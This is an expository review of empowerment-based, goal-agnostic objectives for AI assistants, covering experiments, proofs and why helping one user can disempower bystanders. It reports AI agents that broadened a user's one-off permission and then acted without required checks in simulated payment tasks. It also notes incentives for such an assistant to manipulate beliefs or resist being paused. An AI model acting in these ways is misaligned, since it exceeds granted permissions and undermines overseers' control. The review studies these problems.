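# Goal-agnostic objectives and several people: why alignment with one person may not carry over

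## Goal-agnostic objectives and the people an assistant affects

An objective for training an AI assistant is goal-agnostic if it makes no reference to what the person wants. Developers usually score an assistant on whether it did what somebody asked or whether people liked the result. Under a goal-agnostic objective, they most often score it on how many different things the person can do afterwards. A robot with such an objective would clear a blocked corridor without knowing which room its owner was heading for.

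The best-known measure of "how many different things" is empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, trace it to 2005 work by Klyubin and colleagues, who meant it as a drive for a single organism or robot acting for itself. Researchers later applied it to machines that raise a person's empowerment instead of their own. Much of that work pairs one machine with one person, but in homes and offices, what an assistant does for its user also affects other people.

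### Why anyone would ignore the goal

The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant estimates the person's goal from their actions and then pursues it. Researchers often model this as an assistance game, where an agent works for a person without knowing at first that person's reward function, which scores how good each outcome is for them. In a simple version, the assistant keeps a list of candidate goals with a probability for each. Whenever the person acts, the assistant raises the probability of the goals that the action would serve, and it helps with the most likely one. This works well if the list is short and contains the true goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), who proposed assistance through empowerment in *AvE*, found goal inference to be the better method in that case.

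A helper that infers a person's goal from a list of possible goals can go wrong when the list is long or lacks the true goal. Du and colleagues simulated a person on a grid, surrounded by heavy blocks, and a helper that could move the blocks but could not see the goal. With such a list, the helper sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person was trying to reach. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the helper no new evidence, so it kept its mistaken belief until the trial ended at 1,000 steps.

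A guess can also go wrong because the assistant misjudges what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks a pack of peanuts. If she noticed only one brand on the shelf, a robot that assumes she also saw a cheaper one will conclude that she likes paying more. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, by her true preferences, of the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot shifts its belief towards the opposite of what she wants.

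How bad this gets depends on what one assumes about the errors. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that an adversary can construct a small bias in human behaviour that produces an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human. Better models of people should therefore lead to better assistance, and the case for ignoring goals applies mostly until those models improve.

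Recent language models make a looser version of the same mistake when they take a user's remark about one chore for a standing wish. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting a stale to-do file. When an agent first asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote itself a note for later sessions. By the researchers' rubric, 93% of 599 such notes were broader than the instruction behind them. The researchers then loaded the notes into high-stakes simulated tasks, including payments. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66 to 81% of episodes and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%, compared with less than 1% without notes. The researchers chose tasks where the old permission did not apply, so these figures do not measure how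 often the error occurs in ordinary use. But the error occurred without anyone attacking the system.

Even an assistant that correctly guesses a person's goal must still decide how much to take over. Du and colleagues imagine a person facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person through, but the person remains the main actor only if the robot clears the path. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in programming, where an assistant proposes a large block of code and the programmer accepts it, then spends time repairing the one wrong assumption inside it. The assistant could ask first, but that would interrupt people who are trying to concentrate.

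Goal-agnostic objectives replace a person's goal with the assumption that options are useful for almost anything. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) draw this assumption from instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying alive. Safety researchers usually cite this hypothesis as a reason to fear power-seeking machines, but Franzmeyer and colleagues use it to argue that an assistant can help someone it knows nothing about. If most goals are easier to reach from a position with many possible futures, the assistant can help by giving the person more of them. They acknowledge that this approach isn't guaranteed to help in the worst case.

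### Counting options in bits

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Take a person's action and the state of the world afterwards. An observer who has not seen the action is uncertain about the state. Information theorists call the amount of uncertainty entropy and measure it in bits, one bit being the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Once the observer sees the action, some of the uncertainty goes away, and the average amount that goes away is the mutual information:

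I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the entropy of the state, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the action.

The mutual information depends on how often the person takes each action. Empowerment removes this dependence by using the mix of actions that makes the mutual information largest. An "action" can also be a sequence of moves, in which case the state is the one at the end of the sequence. Salge and colleagues motivate the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because they value being prepared.

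A person stands in the middle of a small grid and has four actions: north, east, south and west. In an open room, each action always leads to a different cell. If the person picks all four equally often, the four resulting cells are equally likely, so H(S) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The action determines the cell, so H(S | A) = 0 and the mutual information is 2 bits. No other mix of actions gives a higher value, which makes the person's empowerment 2 bits. If walls surround the person, every action leaves them in the same cell, and both H(S) and empowerment are 0 bits. An assistant that removes the walls raises the person's empowerment by 2 bits without needing to know which way they want to go.

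When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach, so extra routes to the same state add nothing. Du and colleagues draw a robot that controls four doors, one too small for the person and two that lead to the same location. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening one of that pair and the remaining door.

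The empowerment formula contains no goals, so an assistant that maximises it can fail even with one robot and one human. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that such an assistant can pass over an interface through which the person could attain every goal they might hold, and choose one that offers broad influence over things no goal needs. For example, a wall panel with 1,024 lamp colours provides 10 bits of empowerment, while a panel with four settings for heating and air provides 2. The assistant would therefore install the lamp panel even in a house where everyone is cold and nobody cares about lamps.

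### Effective empowerment and cheaper stand-ins

To find the maximum, a program has to search over all the ways a person might behave, which takes too long in any large environment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) therefore uses effective empowerment, which is the same mutual information computed for the way the person actually behaves. In the open room, someone who always walks north has an empowerment of 2 bits but an effective empowerment of 0, since the observer could have named the cell without watching. Someone who goes north half the time and south the other half has an effective empowerment of 1 bit. The paper's full objective relates each action to a state some random number of steps later, not just to the next one, and sums the results over time, with less weight on the distant future.

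Ellis and colleagues adapted the idea to code. Boilerplate is predictable, so typing it gives a programmer little influence over how the program turns out. The researchers used a language model to estimate how likely each stretch of human-written code is, and trained the assistant to supply the longest stretch whose likelihood stays above a threshold. The assistant therefore stops roughly where the programmer has a decision to make.

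Other substitutes are cruder. For continuous settings, where counting distinct states makes little sense, Du and colleagues simulate many random action sequences and measure the variance of the end states, or how widely they scatter. Franzmeyer and colleagues either count the states a person can reach within a fixed number of steps or compute the entropy of the end states, which also accounts for how likely each one is. An assistant can estimate that entropy by watching the other person, without a simulator of their possible actions.

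For the person's own behaviour, the entropy of end states equals the mutual information between actions and end states only if the world has no randomness of its own. If the floor were so slippery that the person landed in one of the four cells at random, whatever they tried, the outcomes would be as varied as in the open room, but the person would control none of them.

| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Reachable states | Entropy of end states |
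|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, all four directions equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| Open room, always north | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| Walls on every side | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| Slippery floor, random landing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4 | 2 bits |

The count for "always north" is 1 because Franzmeyer and colleagues include only states that the person's own behaviour reaches with some probability. The slippery floor row is the worrying one because an assistant that maximises entropy or variance could score well by making someone's life less predictable.

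### Whom the agents work for

A second actor in the same environment complicates all of these measures. The state of the world includes the helper's position, so a helper that maximises the variety of end states can raise its score by moving itself around. Franzmeyer and colleagues had this problem with their own helper and corrected for it by computing the entropy conditional on the helper's actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents. The user's formula treats another person as part of the surroundings. A colleague standing in a doorway affects the user's score only by limiting what the user can do, as a stuck door would, and the score leaves out anything the colleague loses.

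What goes wrong, and for whom, depends on how many people are principals, meaning that an AI agent acts on their behalf.

Suppose an office has three meeting rooms, and one manager has a scheduling assistant. The manager is the assistant's user and its only principal. Her colleagues are bystanders, meaning that they act in the same environment but nobody has asked the assistant to help them. If the assistant maximises the manager's options, it has a reason to book all three rooms for the whole afternoon, since each booking gives her one more place to meet. It has no reason to release any of them, so her colleagues are left without a meeting room.

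One agent may instead have several principals, as when three flatmates who disagree about the temperature share an assistant that controls the heating. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case, in which one robot acts for any number of people whose payoffs may differ widely. The robot has to combine those payoffs somehow, and a flatmate who works out how may start to exaggerate their preferences.

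In a delegation game, several agents each act for their own principal. For example, one person's agent sells a used car and another person's agent haggles over it. Or ten neighbours each have an agent that tries to reserve one of the street's two charging points. Everyone is represented, but no agent looks after the neighbours as a group. Even if every agent does its best for its own principal, all ten neighbours can end up worse off than they would with a paper rota.

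Evidence from one of these settings does not necessarily apply to another, and a remedy for one may not work in another. A developer could add the colleagues' options to the scheduling assistant's objective, but this would in effect make the colleagues principals, and the developer would then have to decide how much weight to give each person. This fix is not available for ten charging agents from ten different companies.

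### The claim

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner argued in November 2025 that a goal-agnostic objective can look aligned while the assistant deals with one person and turn out to be misaligned once others share the environment. "Misaligned" here means harmful to people the objective leaves out, or to the principals as a group. The assistant's own user, such as the manager with three rooms, may still be very happy with it.

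The claim is only that harm can occur, so a single example is enough to prove it, and the meeting-room example nearly does so in theory. How often the harm occurs, and whether ignorance of goals causes it, are harder to establish. Ignorance is the cause if the assistant holds all three rooms because it doesn't know that the manager wants the small one at three o'clock. If it knew, it would have no reason to hold the other two, and her colleagues could use them. But suppose she and a colleague both need the only room with a projector. An assistant that knows exactly what she wants will take that room every time, and the colleague loses because the assistant works for someone else. Better knowledge of the manager's wishes doesn't help him and may make things worse. One could separate the two explanations by testing a goal-inferring assistant and a goal-agnostic one in the same office, for the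 same user, and measuring what the colleagues lose under each.

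## What experiments and proofs with one person showed

Researchers have already compared goal-inferring and goal-agnostic assistants in the same office setting, but with only one person present. Goal-agnostic objectives do well enough in these studies that people understandably want to use them more widely.

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton applied the idea of raising someone else's empowerment to companion characters in computer games. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed it as a replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics. Du and colleagues cite both papers and describe their own 2020 method as the first, to their knowledge, to succeed with real human users.

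### A trapped person on a grid

On Du and colleagues' grid, the simulated person always stepped towards the goal. In one layout, two blocks trapped the person in a corner. In another, the person stood in the centre with a block on each side. The researchers ran 100 trials per condition and placed the goal at random each time. These layouts favour empowerment somewhat, since a trapped person needs to be freed whatever their goal is.

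The goal-inferring helper worked from a list of candidate goals, which contained either two goals or every square on the grid. In some runs, the researchers left the true goal off the two-goal list. The goal-agnostic helper had no list. It sampled 1,000 possible futures, counted the different arrangements of person and blocks at the end of them, and preferred moves that increased the logarithm of this count. The researchers also tested a version that instead used the variance of the end states, which takes less computation, and a helper that was given the goal.

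| Helper | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance of end states | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
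| Helper that knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

The empowerment helper never failed, but it was slow. In the centre layout, the person needed almost twice as many steps with it as with a goal-inferring helper that had a good short list. The step counts leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps in the third row cover only the half of trials in which the person arrived, probably the easier ones.

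Nearly all of the drop in goal inference's performance came from trials that ended in deadlock, with a block on the goal. Du and colleagues point out that the helper could break the deadlock by switching to empowerment, since moving the block would give the person more places to go.

### A copilot for a difficult landing

Du and colleagues tested the idea with real people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find the game very hard. A copilot program shared the controls and could replace a command it rated as clearly worse than the best one available.

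The copilot could not see the flags, but it received the player's last 20 commands and earned a reward when the craft landed in the right place. Du and colleagues trained one version on this reward alone and gave another a small bonus for empowerment, which they estimated from the scatter of ten random simulated flights. Neither version was strictly goal-agnostic, because both learned from success at the player's actual task. The experiment shows what a goal-agnostic bonus adds to such an assistant.

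With simulated pilots, the benefit depended on the kind of error the pilot made. A pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed 11.6% of its flights when flying alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the copilot that had the bonus. For a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the bonus made no real difference (37.3% against 38.4%).

Twenty people then practised for 25 rounds and played 50 more with each copilot, which kept learning during play. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the bonus. If the bonus had no effect, a gap that large would appear in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such studies. People also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier.

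The evidence that players felt more in control is weaker. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the craft at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some players said the craft was steadier but responded less to the side thrusters, so the bonus, which was meant to increase people's control, seems to have worked partly by slightly reducing it.

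### Learning how much a person's choices matter

Simulating random futures gets harder as the environment grows. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) describes an assistant that learns from past play instead. Its objective is effective empowerment, so it has to estimate how much the person's actual choices influence what happens later.

For one choice and one later state, this influence is the probability of the state given the person's action, divided by its probability for someone who doesn't know the action. Suppose the person in the open room picks each of the four directions equally often. An observer expects them in the north cell with probability 1/4, which rises to 1 if the observer learns that they went north. The ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2 bits. If walls block every direction, knowing the action doesn't change the probability,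 so the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0.

Myers and colleagues estimate the ratio in four steps:

1. Neural networks turn situations into vectors, or lists of numbers. One network receives the current state and both agents' actions, another receives the same without the person's action, and another receives a later state.
2. Training adjusts the vectors so that each moment from past play matches the future that really followed it better than it matches the futures of other moments. Researchers call this contrastive learning.
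3. The program computes how well a moment matches a later state, once with the person's action and once without, and subtracts. Apart from a constant, the difference is the logarithm of the ratio above.
4. The assistant receives this difference as its reward and learns by trial and error to increase it, both now and later. The new play provides more data, and the cycle repeats.

The assistant never estimates a goal, but it does need to see the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game.

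The researchers first returned to the grid with two blocks, where their method and Du and colleagues' older method reached similar scores, though the older one learned faster. On harder versions with up to ten blocks, the older method did worse than a helper acting at random. The perfect scores of 2020 came from layouts with two or four blocks and evidently don't carry over to the harder ones.

Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to copy human play played in place of the person. The scores below are the rewards the pair earned.

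| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In tests with no real people, effective empowerment did best in every kitchen, beating a random assistant by 21 to 40%. That gain is real, but a random assistant is a weak baseline. The method that inferred the person's reward barely beat random behaviour at best and did much worse in the Cramped Room, so we can't tell much from the table about how a good goal-inferring assistant would compare.

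In one episode from the Coordination Ring, the assistant waited until the simulated person put an onion into an empty pot, then added its own onion to the same pot. It followed the person's lead even though filling another pot, which was nearly full, might have produced a soup sooner.

### From influence to reward

Influence is only useful to people if it helps them get what they want. Myers and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 connects the two:

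√E ≤ (β / e) × J

Here E is the person's effective empowerment, summed over time, and J is their average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The number e is about 2.718, and β describes how reliably the person chooses well. Rearranging gives J ≥ (e / β) × √E, so empowerment sets a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof needs four assumptions.

The theorem averages over randomly drawn reward functions, and one of its assumptions is that no state is more likely to be valuable than any other. This doesn't hold for real people, since almost everyone prefers an intact house to a burning one. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want, but a developer needs to know something about people's goals to add it.

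The person must also be noisily rational, which means they choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0. With β = 0 the person picks between them at random, and with β = 2 they choose the better one about 88% of the time.

The proof assumes that every state can be reached from the start under some combination of behaviour by the person and the assistant. It uses this to conclude that the distant future does not depend on where the person is now. That conclusion would fail in a world with irreversible steps, such as breaking a vase.

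Finally, the horizon must be long. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the future counts. The theorem holds only for γ close enough to 1, but it doesn't specify how close. In their grid experiments, Myers and colleagues planned with γ = 0.9, at which a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

The proof connects information to reward through the person's goal, which is a slightly odd foundation for an objective that ignores goals. Over a long enough horizon, no single action determines where the person ends up, but their reward function still does, because it shapes everything they do. An action can then carry information about the distant future only by carrying information about what the person wants. A noisily rational person picks at random among equally good actions, so their actions reveal what they want only if the choice matters to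 them.

Raising the floor also doesn't guarantee a higher average reward. When β = e, the floor is √E, where E is the person's empowerment. Suppose one assistant gives a person an empowerment of 0.04 and an average reward of 0.9, and another gives them 0.25 and 0.6. The floors are 0.2 and 0.5, so both cases satisfy the inequality. An assistant trained to maximise empowerment would choose the second outcome, even though the person would be worse off.

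J is also one person's reward, and the inequality holds whether anyone else gains or loses. Myers and colleagues warn developers to consider whom they empower, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies the case with a second person.

### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

The newest evidence comes from language models. Ellis and colleagues developed Empower, a method that trains coding assistants to stop where the programmer has a decision to make. They used 4,138 competition problems, each with one attempted solution. A language model playing the human wrote these solutions, so the assistants learned what is predictable about a simulated programmer.

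In the main test, another language model played the programmer on 554 problems. In each of up to 50 rounds, the assistant suggested code, and the programmer accepted or rejected it and then added a few words. The test compared this assistant with untrained assistants and with assistants trained on snippets of fixed or random length. The table gives the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

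| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, but its lead in the fifth row could be noise, since the standard errors are about two points. The abstract of the 2025 version claims an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline. Only one pairing in the tables matches that figure, and the abstract of the 2026 conference version by Ellis and colleagues omits the figure.

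The researchers also ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion.

Of the participants, 78% said they would rather use Empower than the other assistant (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. 61% found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that result was not statistically significant.

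Participants accepted roughly 17 of the 208 or so suggestions that Empower made per person, and roughly 21 of the other assistant's 333 or so. They preferred Empower even though they accepted fewer suggestions from it. Ellis and colleagues think that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work. But Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, and people may simply dislike interruptions. Comparing Empower with an assistant that was trained differently but made equally few and equally short suggestions would help separate these explanations. The study doesn't report whether participants solved more problems with Empower.

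How much these results support empowerment is also debatable. Ellis and colleagues replace the mutual information with an upper bound, the entropy of the programmer's next words, and estimate that bound from a single sample. They call the approximation rough. They most directly tested the rule "complete what is obvious, then stop", which may be a good rule even if empowerment is a poor theory of what people want. They tested it only on competition problems and with small models.

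### When a person wants fewer options

Du and colleagues' copilot worked when its empowerment bonus was small. When they made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. It preserved the player's options by preventing the landing, because a craft can go to far fewer places once it is on the ground.

Many ordinary goals leave people with fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child, which leaves them far fewer choices about where to go on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having a child for that reason. In an online discussion of empowerment as an objective for advanced AI, Stephen Zhao adds the examples of tourists who board a deep-sea submarine and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree. He argues that at some point people want to commit to a decision and accept the resulting loss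 of options.

The hovering copilot was badly tuned, and a smaller bonus did help people land. But the researchers found the right size by trying many values and counting landings, which they could do because they knew the player wanted to land. A developer who doesn't know the goal can't tune the bonus this way.

A better defence is that the game is too short. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work to do on the surface, hovering would soon end in a crash, and landing would preserve more options. On this view, many choices that seem to sacrifice options leave a person with more of them later, and an assistant that looks far enough ahead will support those choices. Zhao answers that it is hard to set how far ahead the assistant should look. With a short horizon it hovers, and with a very long one it never lets its user spend any money, because savings always keep more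 possibilities open.

Even a perfect horizon would not help with things that people want for their own sake. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects in *I'd like to separate out 3 claims here* that people want to have fun and avoid suffering, and not as a means to power. A defender can concede this and claim only that empowerment approximates the long-term part of what people want, but someone then has to model the short-term part, which brings back goal inference. Du and colleagues reach a similar position from their experiments and propose combining goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance.

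People also can't always use the influence they have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2022 observation by Reddy, Levine and Dragan that scrambling the keys of an interface doesn't change the mutual information between the user's commands and the next state. Each key still has a distinct effect, but the user doesn't know which key does what.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to fix this while keeping the objective goal-agnostic. They replace mutual information with the logarithm of the number of goals a person could attain, with each goal weighted by how likely the person is to attain it. Someone who can reliably reach any of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, just as in the open room. But the calculation uses a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes. If a person presses the button marked "kitchen" and the lift takes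 them to the garage, the kitchen adds little or nothing to their score.

This deals with scrambled keys, but a craft on the ground could still usually reach fewer goals than one in the air. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which tests an objective of this kind on a grid, also lists less desirable incentives. The assistant might manipulate people's beliefs, or sometimes refuse to let them pause it. The paper calls for tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments.

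## Why one person's gain can be another's loss

When the helper in Du and colleagues' simulation freed a person from a corner, it could push the blocks anywhere, because nobody else was on the grid. Once a second person is there, it matters where the blocks go. The argument that an assistant of this kind will sometimes harm a bystander has four steps:

1. The training score contains the user's empowerment and nothing else.
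2. In most shared places, some actions widen the user's options and narrow the bystander's, because both people need the same space, tools or time.
3. The bystander's loss doesn't lower the score of such an action, unless it also makes things worse for the user.
4. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely, so the assistant learns the harmful action wherever it scores better than every harmless one.

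The last step holds only when a harmful action helps the user more than any harmless alternative does, and in many situations it won't.

None of the steps depends on the goals being unknown. If the score in step 1 measured progress towards the user's inferred goal, the other three steps would still hold unchanged.

### A box in a corridor

A user is stuck behind a heavy box. A bystander in the same building can reach four places, two of them through a corridor. The assistant can leave the box alone, push it into the corridor, or move it aside, where it takes up one of the places the user could otherwise reach. Every action has only one possible result, so each person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of places they can reach.

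| Assistant's action | Places the user can reach | User's empowerment | Places the bystander can reach | Bystander's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the box | 1 | 0 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| Push it into the corridor | 4 | 2 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
| Move it aside | 3 | 1.58 bits | 4 | 2 bits |

An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment pushes the box into the corridor, because this gives the user an empowerment of 2, compared with 1.58 if it moves the box aside. The user gets one more place, and the bystander loses two.

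An assistant that knew where the user wanted to go could block the corridor less often. Suppose moving the box into the corridor opens up four places, moving it aside opens up three of those four, and the user is equally likely to want any of the four. A goal-inferring assistant needs to block the corridor only when the user wants the fourth place, which is a quarter of the time. For the other three, both moves serve the user equally well. If the assistant breaks these ties at random, it blocks the corridor in 62.5% of cases overall, whereas the empowerment maximiser always blocks it.

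The comparison can also go the other way. Suppose the user could reach five places if the box were moved aside, but could reach the place they want only if it were moved into the corridor. The empowerment maximiser would then leave the corridor clear, while the goal-inferring assistant would block it. Simulations with both kinds of assistant are more informative here than theory.

Both people need the corridor, but an assistant can also increase the user's empowerment by restricting the bystander directly. Suppose the user can either walk through a doorway or stay put, and a wandering colleague blocks the doorway half the time. When the doorway is clear, the user's choice determines where they end up, so their empowerment is 1 bit. When the colleague blocks it, the choice makes no difference, so their empowerment is 0. The average is 0.5 bits, and an assistant that confines the colleague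 to a desk raises it to 1 bit.

As with the lamp panel, bits don't measure how useful the options are, so a bystander who lost a kitchen and a bathroom but gained two broom cupboards would still have 2 bits. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concluded that one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. Empowerment ranks them anyway, which can hide a bystander's loss.

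### Defining disempowerment

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures the harm by comparing two assistants in the same environment, with the same user and the same bystander. One is the trained assistant. The other follows a reference policy, such as acting at random or doing nothing. For either assistant, the bystander's total is

J_B(π) = the expected sum of γᵗ × E_B(sₜ; π) over all times t

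Here π is the assistant's policy, and E_B(sₜ; π) is the bystander's effective empowerment in the state at time t, looking a fixed number of steps ahead. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, for example, a permanent loss of 1 bit per step adds up to 10 bits. Disempowerment is the difference between the totals:

D_B = J_B(reference) − J_B(trained)

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is greater than zero. The user doesn't appear in this formula, so it also covers cases where harming the bystander helps nobody.

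The bystander's measured loss depends on the reference policy, and a reference that is bad enough for the bystander makes almost any assistant look harmless. If the alternative to pushing the box into the corridor is doing nothing, the bystander loses 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If the alternative is an assistant that picks one of the three actions at random, the bystander would have had 1.67 bits on average, so the loss is only 0.67 bits.

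Effective empowerment can also miss a bystander's loss of options. A bystander who always walks straight to the same desk has no effective empowerment to lose, even if the assistant locks every other door in the building. In their simulations, Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating empowerment as if everyone moved at random. That seems sensible, but the resulting measure is closer to what the bystander could do than to what the bystander does.

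Counting the states that remain reachable, as some older measures of side effects do, can miss a person's loss of control. Yang and colleagues point out that a place can remain accessible while somebody else decides who gets there and when. If a robot carried the bystander to each of the four places on its own timetable, every place would still be reachable, but the bystander's empowerment would be zero because their choices would have no effect on where they ended up.

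### A theorem about harmful choices

The corridor example proves that harm can occur. Yang and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 is more ambitious and gives a condition under which it must.

The theorem starts from single actions. For an action a in state s, the bystander's local loss is

ℓ_B(s, a) = V_B(s; reference) − Q_B(s, a; trained)

V_B is the bystander's expected total from state s onwards if the assistant follows the reference policy. Q_B is the bystander's expected total if the assistant takes action a in state s and follows the trained policy from then on. The bystander's local loss is V_B minus Q_B. The user's local gain is Q_U minus V_U, which are defined the same way for the user. An action is a local tradeoff if the user's local gain is at least δ_U and the bystander's local loss is at least δ_B, where both thresholds are positive.

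The next quantity, η, measures how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant would in the same states. It adds up the excess over all the states that the trained assistant visits, with less weight on later visits. Finally, ε bounds whatever the bystander gains elsewhere. The theorem says that the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if

η × δ_B > ε

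In the corridor, with doing nothing as the reference, there is one decision and one harmful push, so η = 1 and δ_B = 1. The bystander gains nothing elsewhere, so ε = 0 and the condition holds.

In the proof, Yang and colleagues write the bystander's disempowerment, D_B, as the loss from excess tradeoff actions minus ε, the net gain from every other difference between the two assistants. Since ε is whatever makes the equation balance, assuming that it is smaller than the loss is very nearly the same as assuming that the bystander ends up worse off, which is what the theorem is meant to prove. A developer could hardly check this assumption without measuring D_B, and would then not need the theorem.

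One could instead take ε to cover only real gains, such as a door that the assistant happens to open for the bystander. The assumption would then be something a developer could check, but the theorem would be false. Imagine a delivery robot whose route has three decision points, and ignore discounting:

- At the entrance, the robot can stay out or go in. Going in means propping open a fire door for a moment, which gives the bystander 1.5 bits.
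- At the first junction, it can turn back for good or go on.
- At the second junction, it can turn back for good or go on and park in the bystander's corridor. Parking there helps the user and costs the bystander 1 bit in total.

The reference robot stays out, and would turn back if someone placed it at either junction. The trained robot goes all the way. The bystander gains 1.5 bits and loses 1, for a net gain of 0.5 bits.

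The theorem gives the opposite answer. At both the first and second junctions, going on counts as a local tradeoff with a loss of 1 bit, because the trained robot will later park in the corridor. The same parking is therefore counted twice, so η = 2 and δ_B = 1, and their product of 2 exceeds the real gain of 1.5. Each local loss covers the whole future, so one harmful act can count again at every decision leading up to it. In the published proof, the catch-all remainder absorbs the error.

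The standard way to avoid this in reinforcement learning is the performance-difference lemma. Suppose the assistant follows the trained policy for n steps and the reference policy afterwards. Raising n by one changes the bystander's total only through one more trained action. Adding up these changes from n = 0 gives exactly the difference in the bystander's total between the two assistants. The loss from a single action is V_B(s; reference) − Q_B(s, a; reference), where the reference policy takes over after that action.

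For the delivery robot, this gives −1.5 at the entrance, 0 at the first junction (because the reference robot would still turn back at the second), and +1 at the second junction. The sum is −0.5, which is correct.

The standard lemma assumes that each state has a fixed score, and empowerment breaks this assumption. A bystander in the middle of an open room normally has 2 bits. If the trained assistant is going to push them back to the middle whatever they do, they have 0 bits in the very same position. The full identity therefore needs a second term:

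D_B = Σ d(s) × { V_B(s; reference) − Q̄_B(s; reference) + E_B(s; reference) − E_B(s; trained) }

The sum is over all states s, where d(s) is the discounted number of times the trained assistant visits s and Q̄_B is the average of Q_B over the actions it might take there. The difference between V_B and Q̄_B measures how much the assistant steers the bystander into worse situations. The difference between the two E_B values measures how much less the bystander's choices matter in the same situation because of what the assistant will do next.

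A sound version of the theorem could start from this identity and require the positive contributions to outweigh the negative ones. It would count every harm once, and a developer could estimate each part in a simulator. Predicting harm without a simulation would require assumptions about the environment.

Yang and colleagues give a corollary about bottlenecks. An assistant closes a bottleneck if its action leaves the bystander with strictly fewer reachable states than keeping the bottleneck open would, and lowers the bystander's total by at least δ_B. They state in Proposition A.2 that closing a bottleneck is a local tradeoff whenever it raises the user's total enough. The corollary applies the theorem to an assistant that does this systematically.

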